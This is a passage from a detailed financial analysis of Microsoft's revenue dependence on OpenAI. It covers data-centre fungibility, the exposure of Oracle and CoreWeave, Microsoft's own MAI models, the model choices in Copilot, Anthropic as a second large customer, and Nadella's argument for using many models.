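Microsoft says its data centres are "fungible", meaning that it can use the same machines for different customers and tasks. On the October 2025 results call, an analyst asked Satya Nadella how concentrated Microsoft's AI contracts were. He replied that large contracts help Microsoft build scale now and that its customers would become more varied as more businesses adopted AI, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript in Chinese. Nadella also said that Microsoft turned down some business that didn't suit its long-term plans, and that each time, "the day after, I feel better", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

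Amy Hood told analysts on the same call that the capacity shortage held back Azure most. Microsoft gave scarce machines first to its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub. She couldn't say exactly how much revenue this had cost, but said Azure would have earned more with more capacity. If that is still true and OpenAI gave up machines, Microsoft could use some of them straight away.

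Both executives have an interest in reassuring investors, but their view has some independent support. Herrera reports that Anthropic's listing documents show it must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it doesn't use it all. That is about $6.8 billion a year, compared with the $16 billion a year of computing that the stress example would free. Microsoft has presumably already planned capacity for Anthropic, so the commitment shows that other large buyers exist, but not that they would buy the freed computing.

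Microsoft's ability to move capacity between customers also has limits. Training large models takes thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, while an ordinary business running a finished model needs far fewer chips at a time and often wants them close to its users. Microsoft could divide a large training site among many such businesses, but they wouldn't pay extra for the fast connections.

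The cause of OpenAI's trouble would matter even more. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, demand for computing would move with them, and Microsoft could rent machines to Anthropic. Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, on which it recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the June quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. If businesses everywhere cut their spending on AI, the machines OpenAI uses would become available when other customers didn't want them either. Zitron expects something like this broad cut in spending, while Microsoft mostly assumes in its assurances that demand would move to a competitor.

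Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- Azure's growth in a quarter when OpenAI buys less. If other customers keep growing and fill the capacity, Microsoft is right.
- The price of renting AI chips. A steep fall would mean that Microsoft could reuse the machines only at a loss, even if demand for them remained.
- Changes in Microsoft's accounts. If it wrote down the value of data centres or shortened the expected life of its servers, it would be admitting that they earn less than it had planned.
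- AI revenue without OpenAI, in dollars. Microsoft could publish this at any time, and it would show directly how large the alternative market is.

So far the evidence is mixed. Demand for Azure still exceeded supply in October 2026, a year after Hood's remarks. But *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter was below its forecast of more than $50 billion. This could mean that deliveries were late, or that Microsoft has become more cautious about how much capacity it needs.

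### Oracle and CoreWeave

Relative to their size, Oracle and CoreWeave are more exposed to OpenAI than Microsoft is, but most of Oracle's exposure is still in its backlog. The backlog figures below for both companies date from 2025, when they signed their large OpenAI contracts.

| Company | OpenAI's share of revenue | OpenAI's share of backlog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 7% in fiscal 2026, 11% in the September 2026 quarter | About 45% in December 2025 |
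| Oracle | Not published; the largest contract starts in 2027 | Up to 66% in August 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Not published for 2024, when Microsoft supplied 62% of revenue | Up to 40% in September 2025 |

For Oracle and CoreWeave, the last column shows the value of their OpenAI contracts divided by the backlog each company reported. That is about $300 billion out of $455 billion for Oracle and $22.4 billion out of $55.6 billion for CoreWeave. Both shares are upper limits, because Oracle's reported backlog may not have included the whole contract and CoreWeave had already delivered some of the services under its contracts.

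Microsoft's backlog looks about as exposed to OpenAI as CoreWeave's, but Microsoft has a larger business outside that backlog to absorb a loss. Oracle's contract with OpenAI would bring in an average of $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57.4 billion in fiscal 2025. If OpenAI paid only half, Oracle's shortfall would be $30 billion a year, equal to more than half of that revenue. The same 50% cut in OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would cost Microsoft about 5% of its revenue.

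Microsoft can also pay for its data centres out of its other businesses. Hood said in July that Microsoft expected to "remain free cash flow positive" in fiscal 2027, so it should take in more cash than it spends, including on capital expenditure.

CoreWeave is also indirectly exposed. Microsoft rents computing from CoreWeave and supplies computing to OpenAI, so if OpenAI cut its Azure spending, Microsoft might not renew some of those rentals. CoreWeave would then bear part of Microsoft's loss.

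### The claim that two developers supply over 70% of AI revenue

In the same newsletter, Zitron cites "analyst estimates" that OpenAI and Anthropic together supply over 70% of AI revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He doesn't name the analysts there, and presents Bloomberg's estimate as support.

Bloomberg's estimate covers only Microsoft and OpenAI, not Google, Amazon or Anthropic. It puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%, and Anthropic would add a little. For the combined figure across all three cloud companies to exceed 70%, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to supply roughly that share at Google and Amazon taken together, which the estimate does not measure.

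Anthropic's accounts provide a partial test. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the September 2026 quarter, after growing by 47% in that quarter and 144% in the one before, which implies revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. Suppose Anthropic spent an equal amount on computing from Google and Amazon. That would be at least 70% of the two companies' AI revenue only if they together earned no more than about $23 billion from AI in those six months. OpenAI's purchases from them would raise this limit, and Anthropic's spending on wages and other suppliers would lower it.

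The result also depends on what counts as revenue from Anthropic. If a bank buys access to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon, the bank is Amazon's customer, but the sale depends on Anthropic's model. Including such sales could easily push the share above 70%, but the figure wouldn't be comparable with Bloomberg's 70% because it would measure dependence on two model suppliers as well as on two customers. Without a breakdown from Google and Amazon, the claim is plausible but unproven.

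### How investors reacted

Microsoft's shares fell most sharply before the company published what it earns from OpenAI. In January 2026, the day after Hood said that OpenAI made up about 45% of the backlog, Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value, about a tenth of the total. The same results showed record capital expenditure and slightly slower Azure growth, so OpenAI was only one possible reason for the fall.

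The annual report with the $24.1 billion figure came out in July alongside strong results. Constellation Research reports that Microsoft earned $4.81 a share in the June quarter, above the $4.24 analysts had expected. Gains on its AI investments contributed to those earnings, but revenue was also about $2.4 billion above expectations.

Microsoft's shares rose more than 4% in the first trading after it reported results in October. Herrera reported the rise at 4:38 pm in New York and attributed it to Azure's growth. Bishop published his article on the $10 billion from OpenAI almost three hours later, so many investors had probably bought shares because of Azure's 48% growth before they knew how much OpenAI had contributed to it.

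OpenAI's own investors have reacted more clearly. Dina reports that one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two companies' valuations should be further apart, and that two others said OpenAI might have to list for less than the $1.25 trillion it is asking for. Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion in early December, only 12% more than that. At a lower price, OpenAI would have to give new investors a larger share of the company to raise the same amount of cash for its computing bills, leaving its existing owners, including Microsoft, with a smaller share.

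## Judging whether Microsoft's own models and other customers reduce the dependence

Microsoft's own AI models, called MAI, could succeed fully without changing the 70%, because they replace OpenAI as a supplier and the 70% measures what Microsoft earns from OpenAI as a customer. The Next Web nevertheless judged them by the 70% in August 2026, when it wrote that Microsoft's efforts to spread its risk, including the MAI models, had "not moved the number that matters".

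Suppose Microsoft earns $100 a month from AI, $70 of it from OpenAI and $30 from Copilot subscribers. Answering the subscribers' requests with an outside developer's model costs Microsoft $10. If a smaller MAI model does the same work for $4, Microsoft keeps $6 more, but $70 of the $100 still comes from OpenAI.

If Microsoft passed the $6 saving on to subscribers through lower prices, Copilot would bring in $24 and OpenAI's share would rise to 74%. Satya Nadella told investors in October that Microsoft wanted to pass such savings on, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*.

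Cheaper models could also lower the percentage, but only indirectly. Customers want more computing than Azure can supply, so Microsoft can sell any capacity that Copilot no longer needs. On the same call, Amy Hood said efficiency gains had let Microsoft give more capacity to customers of its Foundry service. MAI models could have the same effect, though Microsoft doesn't publish how much capacity they free.

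### What the MAI models can do

In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that it was developing its own models to set its products apart and to "reduce COGS", the direct cost of what it sells. It was then promoting speech and image models. By the end of July it had announced more than a dozen models, including some for coding and security. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) added seven more.

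The comparisons below use Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) for June, Microsoft's results call for July and 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) for November.

| MAI model | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June) | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Testers preferred it to Sonnet; level with Opus on coding |
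| MAI-Code-1-Flash (July) | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Comparable on the most common Excel tasks, at much lower cost |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (July) | Anthropic's Mythos | Better at half the cost, when combined with Microsoft's security software |
| MAI Code 2 (November) | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of the performance at 40% of the cost |
| MAI Code 2 (November) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of the performance at 5% of the cost |
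| MAI Cyber 2 Flash (November) | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better on a security benchmark, at under 2% of the cost per task |

Whether 98% of the performance is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. If performance means the share of tasks completed, and GPT-6.1 Sol completes 80 tasks out of 100, MAI Code 2 completes about 78. If GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1 a task, switching saves $60 over the 100 tasks. Switching is worthwhile if each of the two extra failures costs less than $30 to fix, which is likely for routine code and much less likely for a bank's payment system.

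Microsoft aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, and it seems to be doing so faster in coding. Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) shows that GPT-6.1 Sol was available in Microsoft 365 Copilot by 3 October, and MAI Code 2 came about six weeks later.

商傳媒 reports that Microsoft built one of these new models, Decision-1.1, which is for automated decisions, on Google's Gemma 4. Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning Google publishes its parameters and anyone can run it. Google can't take back Microsoft's copy, but Microsoft would depend on Google or its own researchers for a better model.

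### Where Microsoft uses them

*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had begun sending some features' requests to its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook came first, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot* on the French site Developpez.com.

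The savings are large where a small model is enough. Nadella said in July that MAI models had cut the cost of chips by 89% for voice features in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and by up to 84% for images in PowerPoint.

By October, MAI-Cyber was handling over 40% of the scans in one of Microsoft's code-security tools, and the cost per scan was 18% lower. The 18% fits the July comparison if it is an average over all scans, because halving the cost of 40% of them would cut the average by 20%.

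Usage in GitHub Copilot is harder to judge. Nadella said that 3 million people used Microsoft's small coding model there in one month, which is 6% of the 50 million users he reported for GitHub Copilot in July. The share of active users is probably higher, since the 50 million may include people who rarely open it. The number of users also doesn't show how much of the work the model did. DoNews' *微软启用自研MAI模型替代OpenAI与Anthropic* (2026), an automated news summary, put MAI's volume in early July at only tens of thousands of prompts a week. Three weeks later, Nadella said that millions of developers had used the coding model, so the summary was either wrong or covered only some of the products.

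### OpenAI and Anthropic inside Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot used to run only on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that it had bugs and was poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. Parekh (2026) quotes him as saying, "At the time, that was heresy," in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

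OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became Copilot's default model in July 2026, two months after Microsoft made Claude the default in several of the same applications, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 was now Copilot's "preferred model", but Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI називає GPT 5.6 «бажаною моделлю» для Microsoft Copilot 365*, points out that it isn't clear what this means, beyond OpenAI's models staying in Microsoft's applications.

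By October, Copilot users could pick GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but few seem to choose a model. Nadella said that 90% of Copilot queries use "auto mode", in which Microsoft's software selects a model for each task. This gives Microsoft a strong position as a buyer, because it can move work between developers without asking its customers to change anything. But Microsoft doesn't publish how many requests each developer's models receive, so there is no figure like the 70% estimate for its dependence on OpenAI as a supplier.

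Having several suppliers also protects Microsoft if one model becomes unavailable. In CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, Nadella says that customers can't be "left high and dry" when that happens. The concern is plausible, since IDM reports that GPT-5.6 Sol became available in GitHub Copilot only after the Trump administration approved a broad release.

One recent change increases Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, lets it run OpenAI's models on its own machines. But since June 2026, OpenAI's own infrastructure has also been able to handle some Copilot requests (Berry, 2026, *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*). For those requests, Microsoft depends on OpenAI's operations as well as its models.

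### Jay Parikh's memo

The August memo in which Jay Parikh told engineers to default to GPT-5.6 Sol was part of an effort to save money. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* first reported that Microsoft had limited its engineers' spending on AI tools. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as much AI as possible regardless of the results. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for a model's work. Every division now has a token budget, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026).

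Parikh's stated reason was that using OpenAI's models more "helps us get greater value from our token investment". This makes sense given the licence. Microsoft presumably pays Anthropic's price when its engineers use Claude, and that price has to cover Anthropic's research and profit as well as its computing. Microsoft mainly pays for chips and electricity when they use an OpenAI model on its own machines. If a task takes 40 cents of computing on either model and Anthropic charges $1, using OpenAI's model saves Microsoft 60 cents.

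The memo therefore shows that OpenAI's models are cheap for Microsoft, not that Microsoft has no alternative. A Microsoft spokesperson said engineers could still switch to other models at any time, according to IT之家's *微软要求开发人员优先使用OpenAI模型* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. But Microsoft already had its own coding model in August, and Parikh, whose group includes GitHub, still wanted engineers to use OpenAI's in the great majority of cases. MAI-Code-1-Flash was evidently good enough for common tasks in Excel but not for most of Microsoft's own programming.

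Parikh also wrote that the default would change as models and products did. Microsoft hasn't said what the default is now. If Microsoft still chooses by cost, MAI Code 2 would be the natural choice, since it needs no outside licence and costs 40% as much to run as GPT-6.1 Sol. If Microsoft's engineers made it their default, that would be better evidence of independence from OpenAI than any benchmark.

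Microsoft still needs OpenAI's newest models to sell AI to other customers. Nadella said the Azure service that offers them "directly benefited" in the September quarter from OpenAI's advances. Hood said customers had paid more per token than Microsoft expected, and linked this to high-quality models. These sales fall outside the 70%, so some of Microsoft's other AI revenue also depends on OpenAI, though Microsoft doesn't say how much.

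### How much other revenue would change the share

On Bloomberg's total, customers other than OpenAI brought in about $10 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026. Revenue from OpenAI is now running at $40 billion a year. At that level, the other customers would have to bring in the following amounts for OpenAI's share to be 70% or lower:

| OpenAI's share | Other AI revenue needed | Multiple of fiscal 2026 |
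| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $17 billion | 1.7 |
| 60% | $27 billion | 2.7 |
| 50% | $40 billion | 4 |

The multiples overstate the difficulty because they compare OpenAI's current pace with everyone else's average over a past year. If Microsoft's AI revenue grows a steady 22% a quarter from the April run rate, it will reach $13.8 billion in the September 2026 quarter. Subtracting OpenAI's $10 billion leaves $3.8 billion for other customers, or about $15 billion a year, so they may already be close to the $17 billion. This estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the growth rate. Growth of 15% a quarter would put other customers at $9 billion a year, and growth of 30% would put them at $22 billion.

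Reaching half would take much longer. The time depends on how fast OpenAI's own spending grows:

| Growth in other AI revenue per quarter | Time from $15 billion to OpenAI's level, if OpenAI stays at $40 billion | If OpenAI grows 10% a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | About 10 quarters | Never |
| 20% | Between 5 and 6 quarters | About 11 quarters |
| 30% | Just under 4 quarters | About 6 quarters |

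Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to September, an average growth rate of at least 32% a quarter. If all of Microsoft's AI revenue from outside OpenAI grew that fast, OpenAI's share could fall to half during 2027 or early 2028. But Foundry provides only part of that revenue, and its growth rate will be harder to keep up as it gets larger.

A fall in OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue means little unless the dollar amount from other customers is rising. With other revenue at $15 billion, OpenAI supplies $40 billion, or 73% of a $55 billion total. If the other customers doubled their spending to $30 billion, OpenAI's share would fall to 57% and the total would rise to $70 billion. The share would also fall to 57% if OpenAI halved its spending, but the total would drop to $35 billion. If OpenAI left altogether, its share would be zero and Microsoft would have lost most of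 its AI revenue.

### Copilot subscriptions

Microsoft had over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats in June 2026 but doesn't publish their revenue. At an assumed average of $20 a month, they would bring in $7.2 billion a year, roughly half of Microsoft's estimated $15 billion in AI revenue from sources other than OpenAI. Raising that $15 billion to $40 billion through Copilot alone would take more than 100 million additional seats at the same price.

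Even Microsoft's biggest sales to other customers are small next to its sales to OpenAI. Nadella described Volkswagen's plan to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees as one of the largest deployments in Europe so far. At $20 a month per employee, it would bring in about $79 million a year, which is less than Microsoft records from OpenAI every day.

Microsoft has many such customers, so losing one would hardly matter. Their use of Copilot also seems to be growing. In the September quarter, daily users rose by almost half, and the number of customers paying for extra usage on top of their subscriptions rose by more than 75%. But CRN noted that Microsoft gave no new seat total in October, after reporting in July that it had added more than twice as many seats as in the previous quarter. Hood mentioned weak sales of some standalone Microsoft 365 products. A seat total may also have become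 less useful, because millions of people now get Copilot through the E7 bundle.

GitHub Copilot is growing faster, though from an unknown base. Nadella said in July that its revenue had "accelerated over 60%" from the previous quarter, which probably means it rose by that much. Microsoft began charging for usage in June, and by late October customers' use of paid credits for GitHub's AI agents had more than doubled since the change.

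Microsoft's own models matter most for profit in GitHub Copilot. In July, Hood said that heavy use of Copilot had reduced margins, and that they improved once Microsoft charged for usage. A cheaper model improves them further. GitHub also sells Copilot Fusion, a feature that combines several models and can cut costs by up to 77%. If Microsoft lets customers keep that saving, usage has to grow more than fourfold for the affected tasks to bring in the same revenue.

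### Anthropic as a second large customer

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The commitment seems to have grown since, because Anthropic's listing documents give a minimum of $44.9 billion, which presumably includes what was left of the original amount. Anthropic may have been the unnamed customer behind the large Azure commitment that Hood reported in October.

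Anthropic is now both a customer of Microsoft and a supplier to it, and Microsoft owns shares in the company. Microsoft had a $3.2 billion paper gain on that stake in the June quarter, which added 33 cents to earnings per share, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually*. These roles can conflict. Replacing Claude with an MAI model in Copilot saves Microsoft money but takes sales away from a company that Microsoft partly owns and that has promised to spend billions on Azure.

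If Microsoft's current revenue doesn't yet include any of Anthropic's minimum of about $6.8 billion a year, adding it would raise AI revenue from sources other than OpenAI to about $22 billion. OpenAI's share, the measure that made headlines in August, would fall from 73% to 65%. But more of Microsoft's AI revenue would come from companies that develop AI models, with OpenAI and Anthropic together supplying 76%.

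Revenue from Anthropic would help offset a loss of OpenAI revenue if Anthropic took customers from OpenAI, but not if businesses in general cut their spending on AI.

Suppose each of two labs has a one-in-ten chance of cutting its spending sharply in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both cut in the same year is one in a hundred. If the only likely cause is a fall in demand for AI in general, the chance is close to one in ten, and the second customer adds revenue but little protection against that fall.

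Size is the other limit. Anthropic's minimum is only about a sixth of what OpenAI now pays.

Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud revenue comes from customers other than frontier model companies. That is more reassuring, because it groups OpenAI with Anthropic and similar developers. If she gave the equivalent figure for AI revenue alone, investors could see whether Microsoft was spreading its risk or adding more customers of the same kind.

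### Satya Nadella's case against relying on a few models

In October, Goldman Sachs analyst Gabriela Borges asked Nadella how he saw the mix of models developing, given that MAI models were catching up and OpenAI made up 11% of the quarter's revenue. Nadella discussed the models but not OpenAI's share of revenue. He said customers might start with the newest model from a leading lab, then combine several, and later train one of their own. Unilever, for example, had switched to an MAI model trained on records of the work done by Unilever's own system. He said he wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to compete "not once a quarter, but for every task".

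This was part of an argument Nadella had been making all year. The Decoder reports that he has promoted open-weight models and warned that a few proprietary ones could capture the value of entire industries. He has also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for opposing distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. In July he told investors that companies shouldn't "outsource their core IP", meaning the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors.

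The Decoder attributes much of this to Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. The argument suits Microsoft, which sells the cloud services, databases and office software that companies use alongside a model. If models become cheap and interchangeable, companies have more money left for those products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have less power to set prices. The Decoder also notes that Microsoft itself was long known for locking customers in.

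However, the argument conflicts with some of Microsoft's other interests. When a business moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's own service to an open-weight model, Microsoft loses a revenue share of about $20 and some of OpenAI's Azure purchases. Its stake in OpenAI also becomes less valuable if many businesses do the same. Microsoft makes up for this only if those businesses run the new model on Azure. An executive who cared only about the next few quarters would have little reason to encourage such a switch.

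Customers also behave as Nadella describes. The number of customers building AI agents with several models on Foundry grew fivefold in a year, and revenue from open-source models there grew tenfold. Microsoft followed its own advice when it paid Anthropic to improve Copilot, even though it already had a licence for OpenAI's models.

His remarks about customers are harder to accept fully. In October 2026 he said that having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" was "not a business as far as I'm concerned", which CRN read as a criticism of other cloud providers. A year earlier, CRN Asia had reported that he was willing to walk away from business that was too concentrated. But he made that earlier remark the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $250 billion commitment, and OpenAI's payments have probably more than doubled since.

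The two positions are compatible. Nadella also said that Microsoft would still sell to very large customers if the price was right. He seems to want many smaller customers in the long run and to rely on OpenAI's spending while Microsoft wins them. That is sensible as long as the other revenue arrives before OpenAI's spending slows.

His advice to customers also has a limit. A company that builds its AI agents on Foundry can change models fairly easily, for example from GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude, but its data, security permissions and agent records stay with Microsoft and would be much harder to move to another cloud.
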